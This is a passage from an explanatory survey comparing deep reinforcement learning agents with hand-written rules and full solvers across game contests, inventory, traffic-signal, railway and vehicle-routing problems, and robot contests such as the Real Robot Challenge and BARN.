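In this table, a dash means that no figure is available.

| Contest or comparison | Year | Type of winner | Training steps | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pommerman | 2018 | Tree search | None | None |
| StarCraft, AIIDE | 2018, 2019, 2023 | Scripts | At most a few hundred games | None |
| StarCraft II, against people | 2019 | Deep RL after imitation | – | 3,072 AI-chip cores and 50,400 processor cores for 44 days |
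| Tetris Link | 2020 | Heuristic | None | None |
| Halite | 2020 | Rules | None | None |
| microRTS | 2020, 2021 | Scripts | None | None |
| CodeCraft, against its author's scripts | 2021 | Deep RL | 125 million | 1 GPU |
| Lux AI, season 1 | 2021 | Deep RL | – | – |
| Kore | 2022 | Rules | None | None |
| Lux AI, season 2 | 2023 | Rules | None | None |
| microRTS | 2023 | Deep RL | 1.5 billion | 70 GPU-days |
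| Generals.io, against Human.exe | 2025 | Deep RL, narrowly | 143 million | – |
| Generals.io, against Human.exe | 2026 | Deep RL | 260 billion | 4 GPUs for 7 days |

Self-play is a poor predictor of whether a learned agent will beat scripts, since both winning and losing agents used it. The 2018 Generals.io agent learned by self-play and lost nearly every game to Human.exe. RAISocketAI could not reliably beat CoacAI until it had trained against CoacAI.

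Simulator speed limits how much experience a team can collect in the time available. It had a huge effect in Generals.io, but it helps less once the network takes up most of the training time. In Lux AI's first season, a learned agent won without the fastest simulator.

Training compute is the best of the three predictors, at least within a single game. In both microRTS and Generals.io, learned agents moved ahead after a large increase in training. Comparisons between games are much less reliable. Winter's agents needed only 125 million samples to beat his scripts, while Kakao Brain's 10 billion steps per policy were not enough in NetHack. NetHack may need more experience because it is harder, but that explains the result only if we can measure difficulty without looking at who won.

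Several cases do not fit even the cautious version. PPO training made Goodfriend's imitator worse on the largest microRTS map. On Kaggle, rule-based agents regained the lead after deep RL had won, but this is a weaker exception because the game had changed. The Pommerman winners needed only an exact model of the game and a few steps of search, without training. For Planet Wars, a game of conquering planets, *GECCO 2025 Results* lists a PPO agent that won 0.3% of its games and a simple greedy heuristic that won 58.8%. Such a large gap could come from very little training or from a fault in the agent, and longer training would fix only the first.

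## Scheduling, routing and inventory: competing with known structure

Operations research is the mathematical study of planning decisions, such as how much to stock, when to switch a traffic light and which van should carry which parcel. It is a hard field for learned agents because much of each problem's structure is already known, and researchers have spent some seventy years working out good policies. A StarCraft programmer has to discover good tactics, but railway planners know the track layout, and a shopkeeper knows that ordering ten units adds ten units to the stock. The main unknowns are things like tomorrow's demand or the next breakdown.

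In scheduling, routing and inventory tasks, a learned agent may compete against a full solver, which searches a model of the task for a good plan, or a simple rule, which computes the next action with a short formula. People wrote nearly all of these rules by hand, though researchers have begun to evolve scheduling rules with language models. An agent that loses to a simple rule has failed to find a one-line formula that its network could probably have represented.

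### How much stock to order

Suppose a shop orders one product every evening and the supplier delivers overnight. Each unit left over at the end of a day costs 1 in storage, and each customer who has to wait for the next delivery costs 9. Daily demand is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Under a *base-stock policy*, the shop orders enough every evening to bring the stock back to a fixed level $S$, so it only has to choose $S$.

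| Level $S$ | Average units left over | Average customers waiting | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |

The shop can find the answer without the table. Raising the level from $S$ to $S+1$ costs an extra $h$ in storage if demand is at most $S$, and saves a shortage cost $b$ if demand is higher. This is worth doing as long as $b\,P(D > S)$ exceeds $h\,P(D \le S)$, so the best level is the smallest $S$ for which

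$$P(D \le S) \ge \frac{b}{b+h}$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.90. Demand is at most 3 with probability 0.80 and at most 4 with probability 0.95, so the best level is 4.

If there is no fixed charge per order and customers are willing to wait, no policy does better than this rule in the long run, so a learned agent can at best match it. The rule is still optimal when delivery takes several days, provided the shop counts the units already on order and uses the demand over the whole delay plus one day.

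Learned agents have a chance when customers leave instead of waiting for stock. Two shops with the same total on order may then need different orders, because one delivery arrives tomorrow and the other in four days. The base-stock rule ignores this difference in timing. If up to 20 units can arrive on each of the next four days, there are $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible delivery schedules, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Theorists have developed better simple rules in response. *Asymptotic Optimality of Inventory Projection in Dual-Sourcing Systems* (2022) is part of the work proving that such rules come close to the best possible cost in certain extreme cases, such as when one supplier's deliveries take very long.

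Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2022), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, tested a learner on three problems of this harder kind: lost sales, a choice between a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one, and chains of warehouses. The learner, trained with A3C, an older relative of PPO, matched the best existing rules and approximations, though those rules are not optimal for these problems. The initial tuning took a lot of computing time. The researchers thought the method most promising for problems that don't yet have a good rule.

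Later learners made better use of the fact that a shop's orders do not influence demand. Because of this, a record of one day's demand shows what every stock level would have cost that day. If five customers come, level 4 costs 9 and level 5 costs nothing, whichever level the shop used. An agent that instead tried levels 4 and 5 on separate days would need about 90 days of each before the difference between them reached two standard errors. With replayed demand, 76 days of records are enough, and the same records can be used to evaluate every other level.

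*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, turning historical data into a simulator and computing directly how a small change in the policy would have changed the total cost. Its agent outperformed simple rules like those derived above, as well as standard deep RL, both in simulation and in real use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to networks of warehouses. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), one general-purpose learner matched or beat the established rules on several classic problems with little tuning. The researchers also built known properties of the best policy into the network to improve it further.

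None of these comparisons was an open contest, but the trend is fairly clear. Agents that learned by plain trial and error matched the simple rules, and learned agents outperformed them once they used the same structure as the rules.

### A traffic light that compares queues

Max-pressure control is a simple rule for traffic lights. It gives the green light to the movements that take cars from long queues to short ones. Let $q_{ij}$ be the number of cars on road $i$ waiting to enter road $j$, and let $r_{jk}$ be the share of cars on road $j$ that will continue to road $k$. The pressure of the movement from $i$ to $j$ is

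$$w_{ij} = q_{ij} - \sum_k r_{jk}\, q_{jk}$$

For each green phase, the controller multiplies the pressure of every movement the phase allows by the number of cars that can get through, adds up the results, and picks the phase with the largest total.

Suppose a junction has two phases, and every movement lets through the same number of cars. On the road leading south, 12 cars are waiting to go straight on and 6 to turn. Half the traffic on that road goes straight on and half turns, so the road counts as having 9 cars, the average of the two queues.

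| Movement | Cars waiting | Weighted queue ahead | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North to south | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| South to north | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| East to west | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| West to east | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The north–south phase has a pressure of 8 and the east–west phase has a pressure of 13, so east–west gets the green light. A rule based only on the number of waiting cars would have given the green light to north–south, because 20 cars are waiting there and only 16 on east–west, and many of those 20 would have driven straight into the next queue.

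The reason for subtracting the queue ahead lies in the sum of the squared queue lengths, which is large when a few queues are very long. Moving one car from a queue of $a$ to a queue of $b$ changes this sum by

$$(a-1)^2 + (b+1)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = -2(a-b) + 2$$

so the greater the difference, the greater the reduction. Varaiya (2013), in *Max Pressure Control of a Network of Signalized Intersections*, used an argument of this kind to prove a strong result. If any controller can stop the queues from growing without limit, max-pressure can too, and it does not need to know how much traffic to expect.

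The proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues, and it shows only that queues will not grow forever. It does not show that the rule minimizes average journey time, the measure most studies use, so a learner can beat the rule on that measure without contradicting the theorem.

In *Expression Might Be Enough* (2022), Zhang, Wu and colleagues extended the max-pressure rule to also count moving cars close to the junction. The extended rule, which involves no training, beat the baseline learned controllers. They then gave the rule's quantities to two learned controllers as inputs, and both did better than the rule. The earlier controllers had therefore lost at least partly because of their inputs.

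Results also depend on the road layout. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon (2021) tested learned controllers and max-pressure on more realistic junction layouts. Several learned methods that had done well on regular grids did worse when the layouts and sensors changed. Deep Q-learning with a separate learner at each junction, a comparatively simple method, outperformed the more elaborate ones in many cases.

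### Trains that cannot reverse

The best record of contests in this field comes from Flatland, a simplified railway simulator developed by SBB, the Swiss national railway. Trains move along a grid of tracks towards their stations. They cannot reverse, and they break down at random. If two trains enter a single track from opposite ends, neither can move again for the rest of the episode. This *deadlock* may also hold up every train behind them.

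A path planner won the first Flatland contest (*Winning Solution of the AIcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020*, 2021). The 2020 contest, at NeurIPS, drew more entries with learned agents. According to *Flatland-RL* (2020), entries in the final round had eight hours to solve as many networks as they could, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones with more trains. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 297.5 for the winning planner and 214.2 for the best reinforcement learning entry, or 72% of the winner's score.

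The winning team, An_Old_Driver, built a full solver with no learned part. It works in three stages:

1. It plans the trains one at a time. Each gets the quickest route that avoids every cell at the moments when an earlier train will occupy it.
2. It improves the plan by repeatedly discarding the routes of a few trains, planning them again and keeping the new routes if they are better.
3. After a breakdown, it keeps the order in which trains were due to pass through each cell. A train waits for those ahead of it even if its own track looks free.

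The first plan has no collisions, so its order never leaves trains waiting for each other in a circle, and keeping that order prevents deadlocks. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the team's own account, says the software can plan routes for thousands of trains within a few minutes. A learner has to learn about deadlocks by causing them, which raises the same credit-assignment problem as in NetHack.

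In the 2021 contest the gap looked far worse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM*, give the final scores as 141.0 for An_Old_Driver and 27.9 for the best reinforcement learning entry. There were 15 stages of ten test cases each, with 7 trains in the first stage and 425 in the last. The score for each case was

$$\bar R = 1 + \frac{\sum_i R_i}{N\,T_{\max}}$$

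where $N$ is the number of trains, $T_{\max}$ the length of the episode and $R_i$ the penalty for train $i$, written as a negative number. Suppose two trains are both due at step 80 of a 100-step episode. One arrives at step 90 and loses 10 points. The other never arrives. It loses 20 points for time and another 15 because it ends up 15 cells from its station. The score is $1 - 45/200 = 0.775$, although half the trains failed to arrive.

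A total of 27.9 out of a possible 150 is surprisingly low under such lenient scoring. The cause is probably the rule that an entry could advance to the next stage only if at least 25% of its trains had arrived. An entry that earned 0.7 per case would have 28 points after four stages, so the fivefold gap is probably due more to the learned entries dropping out early than to their running each network badly.

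After the contest, Jiang and colleagues trained a PPO agent that scored 125.3, which would have put it third, behind two planners. Earlier learners had flattened the branching routes ahead of a train into one long list of numbers. Jiang and colleagues kept the branches, using a network designed for tree-shaped data, and rewrote the slow code that produced them. Their agent could then look more than ten branchings ahead, while earlier ones had typically looked three ahead. Better observations closed most of the gap, as they had for KEEP in CAGE 4.

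They first trained the agent on the contest's own reward plus a bonus for arrivals and a penalty for deadlocks, and it left 21% of the trains at their starting stations. In the second phase they dropped the contest reward and added a bonus for each departure. The share of trains that departed rose to 99.2%, and the agent's score on the contest reward rose from 0.859 to 0.920. Some of this gain may have come from longer training.

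Even so, only 66.4% of this agent's trains arrived, compared with 88.0% of the winning planner's. The agent might also have been too slow to finish in a real contest. At the average times that Jiang and colleagues report, running all 150 cases one after another would take about 21 hours, and the 2020 contest allowed eight hours.

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one network to decide when each train departs and another to route it. Sending a train out uses the same "forward" command as driving it, and fewer than 15% of the forward commands in their runs were departures. A single network therefore gets few examples of the decision that most affects how crowded the tracks become. Both networks learned by imitating a solver, a tree search that tried out moves in the simulator, rather than by PPO.

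A planner delivered the most trains when there were 7 or 10, but in heavier traffic the learned pair delivered more than either the planner or the agent of Jiang and colleagues. With 80 trains, the learned pair delivered about half, and no more than 5% ended in deadlock. When the researchers replaced the departure network with a greedy rule, trains in dense traffic deadlocked about as often as when every decision followed a greedy rule.

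This may be the first sign of a learned agent outperforming a full solver on Flatland, but the comparison has weaknesses. Castagna and colleagues describe their planner as An_Old_Driver's method, yet it often caused deadlocks, which the original software was built to avoid, so they may have tested only its first stage. They also ran every train at full speed, which makes traffic denser. They acknowledge that the baselines were designed for mixed speeds and did much worse as a result.

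In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) had their learner imitate a solver that sees the whole network. The learner did up to 23% better on difficult cases than the learned method they started from. A new Flatland contest ran from May to June 2026, with separate tracks for operations research and multi-agent reinforcement learning, according to ECML-PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*.

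Full solvers still lead in other work on trains. DISPLIB, a 2025 contest in real-time train dispatching, gave first prize to a custom tree search and third to a solver based on integer programming, which states the timetable as equations with whole-number unknowns. The second-placed team combined two solution methods and scored highest for solution quality, but the judges also considered the novelty of each team's report.

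### Greedy rules against neural networks

A neural network can also lose to a rule that a first-year student could write. For example, a workshop may have jobs that clash because they need the same machine at the same time. These jobs form a graph, with a node for each job and a line joining any two that clash. Choosing as many jobs as possible without a clash means finding a *maximum independent set*, the largest set of nodes with no two joined. No known method solves large cases of this problem exactly in reasonable time.

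*Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network afresh on each graph. There is no reinforcement learning. The network gives every node $i$ a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i + 2\sum_{(i,j)} p_i\, p_j$$

where the second sum runs over all joined pairs. The first term favours choosing many nodes and the second penalises clashes. The program then rounds the numbers to 0 or 1 and, if any clash remains, removes one of the two nodes. Its authors reported that the method performed as well as existing solvers or better, and that it could handle problems with millions of variables.

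Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared a graph neural network with a simple rule for finding a large set of nodes in which no two are neighbours. The rule adds the node with the fewest neighbours to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. On a chain of five nodes, it takes one end and deletes the node beside it, does the same with the remaining three nodes, and then takes the last node. The resulting set has three nodes, the maximum. On random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, the rule found much larger sets than the network, in much less time.

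In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Schuetz and Brubaker, 2023), the network's designers answered that greedy rules are expected to do well on sparse graphs, and that one problem is not a fair test of a general method. Replying to a second critique, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) pointed to their later work on graph colouring, where their networks beat greedy rules on dense graphs. These points reasonably limit what the critics showed. But the original paper used these sparse graphs to support its claim, and it should have included the greedy rule in that comparison.

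*Unrealized Expectations* (2025) compares a wider range of AI methods with classical ones, including KaMIS, a full solver. It suggests a theoretical reason why the networks do poorly. A graph network with a few layers decides whether to include each node using only information from nearby nodes, and on large random graphs such local methods can find independent sets at most about half as large as the best. This limit could help explain a loss to a solver, but it does not explain the loss to the greedy rule, because simple greedy rules already find sets about half as large as the best.

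In the wildfire track of the 2025 MOASEI contest, learned agents roughly tied with a greedy rule. Teams of agents fought spreading fires while other agents ran out of suppressant and dropped out. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) reports that two entries with neural networks shared first place. Neither scored significantly better than the organisers' baseline, which always fights the smallest fire, although each policy played 256 games in each of three settings. A baseline that always fights the largest fire did much worse, so the strength of a simple rule depends on choosing the right one. The 2026 contest offered no further comparison, since only one team submitted a final entry, a planner for ride-sharing.

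### A prize for every parcel

The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition is the strongest case for learning in this field. Before it, deep learning had failed to outperform operations research baselines on routing, according to Kool, Bliek and colleagues (2022) in *The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition*. The contest had a static part, in which the planner knows all the customers in advance, and a dynamic part, in which orders arrive throughout the day. Eindhoven University of Technology, one of the organisers, expected new machine learning techniques to do well on the dynamic part.

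In the dynamic problem, the planner decides at regular intervals which orders to send out and by which routes. Each customer has a time window, and a van that has left cannot change its route. Some orders must leave at once to arrive on time. The others can wait, and waiting may save money if another order comes in from the same street, so the best choice depends on future orders.

The contest company ORTEC gave every team a state-of-the-art solver for the static problem and a basic strategy for using it on the dynamic one. Teams didn't have to learn how to route vans and could concentrate on which orders to send. The overall winner, a team called Kleopatra, combined a neural network with a routing solver, as Baty, Jungel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*.

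The network looks at the current orders and gives each order $j$ a prize $\theta_j$. The solver then chooses which orders to serve, and the routes, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{j\ \text{served}} \theta_j \;-\; \text{cost of the routes}$$

The route plan must include every urgent order and respect the time windows and van capacities. Suppose order A is urgent, B and C can wait, and the network assigns prizes of 5 to B and 4 to C. A's prize makes no difference because A has to be dispatched.

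| Orders sent now | Prizes for B and C | Cost of the best route | Prizes minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| A and B | 5 | 21 | −16 |
| A and C | 4 | 27 | −23 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 28 | −19 |

The solver sends A and B, because B is almost on the way, but leaves out C, which would add 7 to the cost for a prize of 4. If the network predicted no more orders near C that day, it could raise C's prize to 8, and the solver would send all three.

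Baty and colleagues prove that dividing the work this way never excludes the best possible decision. In any situation, the solver will reproduce that decision if each order that should go has a huge positive prize and each order that should stay has a huge negative one. The network only has to find prizes that work, and the routes are always legal because the solver searches only legal routes.

Training the network was difficult because the solver's answer changes in jumps. Raising C's prize from 4 to 5 changes nothing, so the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps gets no signal. Adding random noise to the prizes and averaging the solver's answers fixes this. A slightly higher prize then makes C slightly more likely to go out, and training can use that change.

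The team made its training examples by solving whole days with all the orders visible from the start, which showed which orders a planner with perfect foresight would have sent out at each point. Training raised an order's prize if this hindsight plan sent it out more often than the noisy solver did, and lowered the prize if the plan sent it out less often. A plan made with perfect foresight can be a bad model for a planner without it, and Baty and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the method worked so well.

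Kleopatra's winning agent was therefore a hybrid rather than a deep RL agent. It learned by imitation, and a full solver produced its routes. Since all the teams had a strong solver, much of Kleopatra's lead in the dynamic part probably came from the learned prizes, which accounted for future orders, the one thing missing from the solver's model. Conditions were favourable, since the planner had access to the order distribution and unlimited vans, but Baty and colleagues say the method would also work with historical data and a limited fleet.

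Researchers have since used the contest problem to test new ways of combining the two parts. *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers* (2025) uses it to test a training method for solvers that improve a plan through small changes and do not guarantee the best answer. Most solvers that are fast enough for a delivery company are of this kind. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) cites related work on restocking shops by van and directing fleets of driverless taxis.

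## Robot contests: simple controllers, real hardware and drone racing

Nobody can model how a cube slips between a robot's fingertips as well as a delivery company can predict a van's journey from a table of distances. Robot learners still usually practise in a simulator, because a real machine gives them far too little experience. Each of Kakao Brain's NetHack policies trained for 10 billion steps, which would take a robot making 20 decisions a second nearly 16 years of continuous operation.

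In the Real Robot Challenge, teams sent programs over the internet to a group of real robots in Germany (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021, *Real Robot Challenge*). Each robot has three fingers above a round arena, and each finger has three motors. The motors accept 1,000 commands a second, but the cameras report the object's position only ten times a second, so a program often acts on old information. Wear is also a concern, so the organisers built a sturdier version of an existing robot, limited the force of its motors and made it test itself after every run (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023, *Real Robot Challenge 2022*).

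Seven teams reached the real robots in 2020 and ran them for about 250 hours in total. At 20 decisions a second, that is about 18 million steps, less than twice as many as a single learned agent needed in simulation the following year.

### Hand-written plans for lifting a cube

In a 2020 robot contest, each program had two minutes to move a 6.5 cm cube to a target. Level 1 only required pushing the cube across the floor, while level 4, which counted four times as much, required lifting it to a given position and turning it to a given orientation. The organisers measured the remaining error 1,000 times a second, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted it from the score.

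The leading teams all linked hand-written movements in a state machine. Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021), in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, describe the winning program, which works as follows:

1. It moves the cube to the centre of the arena and, at level 4, turns it until the orientation is roughly right.
2. It picks a contact point for each finger. It rejects the grip if the fingers cannot reach these points or could not hold the cube against a push from any direction.
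3. It searches for a path to the target along which the fingers can keep this grip. If it finds none, it tries another grip.
4. It moves the fingers along the path, and plans again if the cube falls.

The program also won the next phase, which replaced the cube with a thin bar 8 cm long. The camera system often got the bar's orientation backwards, but the program followed its planned finger movements without using the camera readings. In the cube phase, it added small learned corrections to its commands, a technique called residual learning, so it was not purely scripted.

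The second-placed team beat the winner at levels 1 and 3 but lost 48,572 points per run at level 4, compared with the winner's 21,428. *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (Funk, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why. It reports tests of three teams' controllers on the real robots with three kinds of grip. The runner-up's controller, which drives the fingertips towards the target without checking whether the grip will hold, dropped the cube in 39 of 135 trials, while the winner's planner dropped it in none. But the winner's planner dropped the cube eight times in a separate set of 20 trials without an orientation target, so a few trials on hardware can easily give the wrong impression of a controller.

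These controllers have so few adjustable numbers that a program can tune them on the robot itself. The planner has two, which set its speed. Fifty rounds of automatic tuning, which took about 12 hours, cut its average final error at level 3 from 2.15 cm to 0.53 cm. Twelve hours of robot time would give a deep RL agent very little experience.

### The phase that a deep RL team won

A learned agent did win in 2021, when the contest dropped the orientation target. Programs had to carry the cube to ten positions in turn, with a new target every ten seconds after the first 30 seconds.

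| Place | Method | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep RL | −11,586 |
| 2 | Script, developed from the 2020 runner-up's | −14,714 |
| 3 | Hybrid: learned contact points, classical finger control | −29,333 |

A program that kept the cube at the right height but 7.5 cm to one side of the target throughout would get the winner's score. The runner-up's score corresponds to an offset of 9.6 cm.

*Solving the Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) describes how the winning agent learned to move a cube to a target. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step unless the cube was within 2 cm of the target horizontally, plus a penalty if the cube was at the wrong height. An untrained agent almost never gets the cube within 2 cm, so at first it has little to learn from. The team therefore used *hindsight experience replay*. When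 the robot pushes the cube to the wrong place, the program also stores the attempt as if that place had been the target, so that it counts as a success.

In this way the agent learned to push the cube around, sometimes lifting it by accident. The team did not rewrite the target's height, because the cube is nearly always on the floor early in training and rewritten heights would often have penalised the agent for lifting it. Training took about 10 million steps, or six days of simulated time.

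Bauer and colleagues compared how the top two entries behaved. The script held the cube firmly and rarely dropped it, but it moved slowly. The learned agent dropped the cube more often, but it recovered quickly and moved fast. They write that an engineer would probably not have designed such a careless style, but that it worked well under a score that adds up the error over time.

The change of task probably helped the learned agent too, because Level 4, which had decided the 2020 contest, was gone. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022) put the orientation target back in simulation, and the winning method failed completely when trained from scratch. Its average orientation error for the cube was 142°, compared with 126° for an agent trained only on position. Starting from the position-only agent's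 networks reduced the error to 76°, which is still large.

More experience seems to have helped with orientation. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a simulator that runs on a graphics processor. A policy trained in it brought the real cube to a target position and orientation in 55% of attempts. Gürtler and colleagues report 66% for PPO policies trained with the same kind of simulator. Neither result was scored on the contest's scale, so we cannot say whether these policies would have beaten the 2020 script.

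### Good in simulation, worse on the robot

McCarthy and colleagues' agent scored −6,198 in simulation but −11,489 on the real robot. The real cube slid more easily, and sometimes a finger got stuck pressing it against the wall. The team fixed this by adding a hand-written rule to their otherwise pure reinforcement learning entry. If the cube had not reached the target within 50 steps (2.5 seconds), the robot made random movements for seven steps.

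Simulation scores were also a poor guide to which agent to submit. Wang and colleagues trained three agents that differed only in their random seed. The agent that did best in simulation, scoring −5,447, did worse on the real robots (−11,129) than another agent that scored −6,376 in simulation and −9,417 on the real robots.

*Domain randomisation* reduced the problem. It changes the simulator's friction, masses and other properties at random in each episode, so the agent cannot rely on exact values. Wang and colleagues first trained their agents normally and then added a period of randomised training. The average score on the real robots improved from −11,864 to −8,162, while the simulation score hardly changed. Agents trained with randomisation from the start scored only −15,936 on the real robots, because the harder simulation kept them from learning the task well.

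The 2022 contest banned hard-coded behaviour, so its results don't compare scripts with learners. Teams had to learn from recordings of other policies, without collecting new experience for training. The winners trained a network to pick out the expert recordings and then imitated them. They scored about 785, compared with 714 for the best of five standard algorithms that the organisers tested, which shows that a simple learning method can also beat a more complicated one on real hardware.

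### BARN: driving through narrow gaps

BARN, a yearly contest since 2022, has a wheeled robot drive through an obstacle course with only a few centimetres to spare. Teams first compete in simulation, and the best go on to physical courses made of cardboard boxes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, their report on the 2026 contest, give the simulation score for a run without a collision as

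$$s = \frac{T^*}{\min\left(\max(T,\, 2T^*),\, 8T^*\right)}$$

where $T$ is the robot's time and $T^*$ the time it would need to drive the shortest path at top speed. A collision or a failure to arrive scores 0. If $T^*$ is 5 seconds, any time up to 10 seconds earns the maximum of 0.5, and 20 seconds earns 0.25. Driving faster than half the ideal speed therefore gains nothing, while one touch loses everything. The fast, careless style that won the 2021 cube task would do badly here.

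In 2022, an end-to-end learned system from Temple University did best in simulation but came last of three on the physical courses, according to Clearpath Robotics' *Jackal UGV Shines in ICRA 2022 Autonomous Navigation Challenge* (2022). *Beyond Visibility Limits* (2025) names DRL-VO, which uses deep RL, as the best method in simulation that year. The team that won on the physical courses used a planner with adjustable settings and tuned them in the 30 minutes allowed on site. Clearpath, which makes the robot, blamed the learned system's last place on overfitting to the simulated courses.

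The number of teams doubled to ten in 2023, and many still had trouble with dense obstacles and higher speeds, according to *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023). In 2024 the team LiCS-KI won with a learned agent, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained by imitation. Since then, every team in the physical finals has used classical methods.

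| Year | Finalist | Simulation score | Successful physical runs, of 9 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | RobotiXX | 0.4873 | 3 |
| 2025 | EW-Glab | 0.4736 | 1 |
| 2025 | RRSL (winner) | 0.3558 | 7 |
| 2025 | UVA AMR | 0.3475 | 1 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT (winner) | 0.4975 | 7 |
| 2026 | EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 |
| 2026 | UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 |
| 2026 | Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 |

IN2BOT, which won both parts of the 2026 contest, is a classical system. It plans a route with A\*, a standard path search, and uses the laser scanner to find gaps around the robot. It chooses a direction that leads towards the route, keeps clear of obstacles and stays fairly close to the last choice. Fuzzy rules, which blend conditions such as "near" and "far" instead of switching between them, slow the robot before sharp turns and narrow gaps. If something enters the safety zone ahead, a final rule stops the robot and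 turns it towards the side with more room.

A score of 0.4975 means that IN2BOT completed at least 498 of its 500 simulated runs, but it completed only 7 of 18 on the physical courses. The organisers had made these courses harder than in earlier years, so the drop is only partly due to the simulator. But RRSL won after placing seventh in simulation, which also suggests that a mismatch between simulator and robot affects classical methods as well as learned ones.

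Classical methods may be easier to fix. Xiao and colleagues say such systems still do best in very tight spaces because they are robust, easy to debug and, above all, easy to tune. In 2026, teams had 20 to 25 minutes per course for tuning and timed runs. Before tuning, only one of 12 attempts succeeded. An engineer who sees the robot clip a box can immediately increase the safety margin, but a neural network has no single number to change for the same effect.

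The recent finals are still weak evidence against learning, because no learned agent drove in them. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest, LiCS-KI had qualified with a reinforcement learning system, placing fourth in simulation with a score of 0.4611, but could not compete because its team member fell ill. Luck also affected the order of the classical teams. In 2026, EW-Glab led after two courses, then lost its wireless connection to the robot for most of the third and completed no runs there.

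Learned systems also trail in simulation, though by less than their record on physical robots might suggest. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports a score of 0.4313 for a learned policy on the 300 public courses, which are not used for the ranking. The policy finished 86% of its runs and earned nearly full marks on each of those. It was fast enough, and almost all the points it missed were on runs it didn't finish.

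### Walking with a few dozen numbers

Some controllers are much simpler than these planners and still compete with deep RL. Walking is rhythmic, and *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact by giving each joint its own oscillator. In a basic form, the target angle of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\left(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\right) + b_i$$

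$a_i$ sets how far the joint swings, $b_i$ the middle of the swing, and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. A standard motor controller then converts the difference between the target and actual angles into a torque.

If $a_i$ is 20° and $b_i$ is 10°, the joint swings between −10° and 30°. If the fast half of the cycle takes a quarter of a second and the slow half takes half a second, the joint completes four cycles every three seconds. With three numbers per joint and two shared speeds, a robot with six joints needs 20 numbers.

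A search method called CMA-ES chooses the few dozen parameters in Raffin and colleagues' controllers. It tries a batch of settings, adds up the reward each one earns over a whole episode, and moves the next batch towards the settings that did best. Because it uses only the totals, late or rare rewards cause little trouble.

The oscillators are *open-loop*, meaning they run without feedback from the robot's surroundings. A noisy sensor therefore cannot disrupt their rhythm, and the paper reports that the method tolerates a lot of sensor noise. It also worked on a real robot straight from simulation, without randomised training or a specially designed reward, in a test where deep RL algorithms failed. But without feedback, the robot cannot step over an obstacle or catch itself after a push.

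This supports the knowledge explanation. A person supplied the fact that walking is a repeating motion, which left only a few parameters to find. A deep RL agent has to learn the rhythm, and it may find a gait that works only in the simulator.

An earlier result had already raised doubts about the standard walking tasks, which run in the MuJoCo simulator. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained *linear policies*, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. With 17 readings and 6 motors, such a policy has 102 weights. Random search tries a small random change to all the weights and the opposite change, then moves the weights towards whichever earned more reward. This method needed no more samples than the best deep RL algorithms of the time and at most a fifteenth of the computation used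 by the fastest of them.

Recht argued in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that success on these tasks came more from exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than from learning a reasonable way to walk. Deep RL has improved since then, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The linear policies were also learned by trial and error, so they are evidence against using large networks for these tasks rather than against learning.

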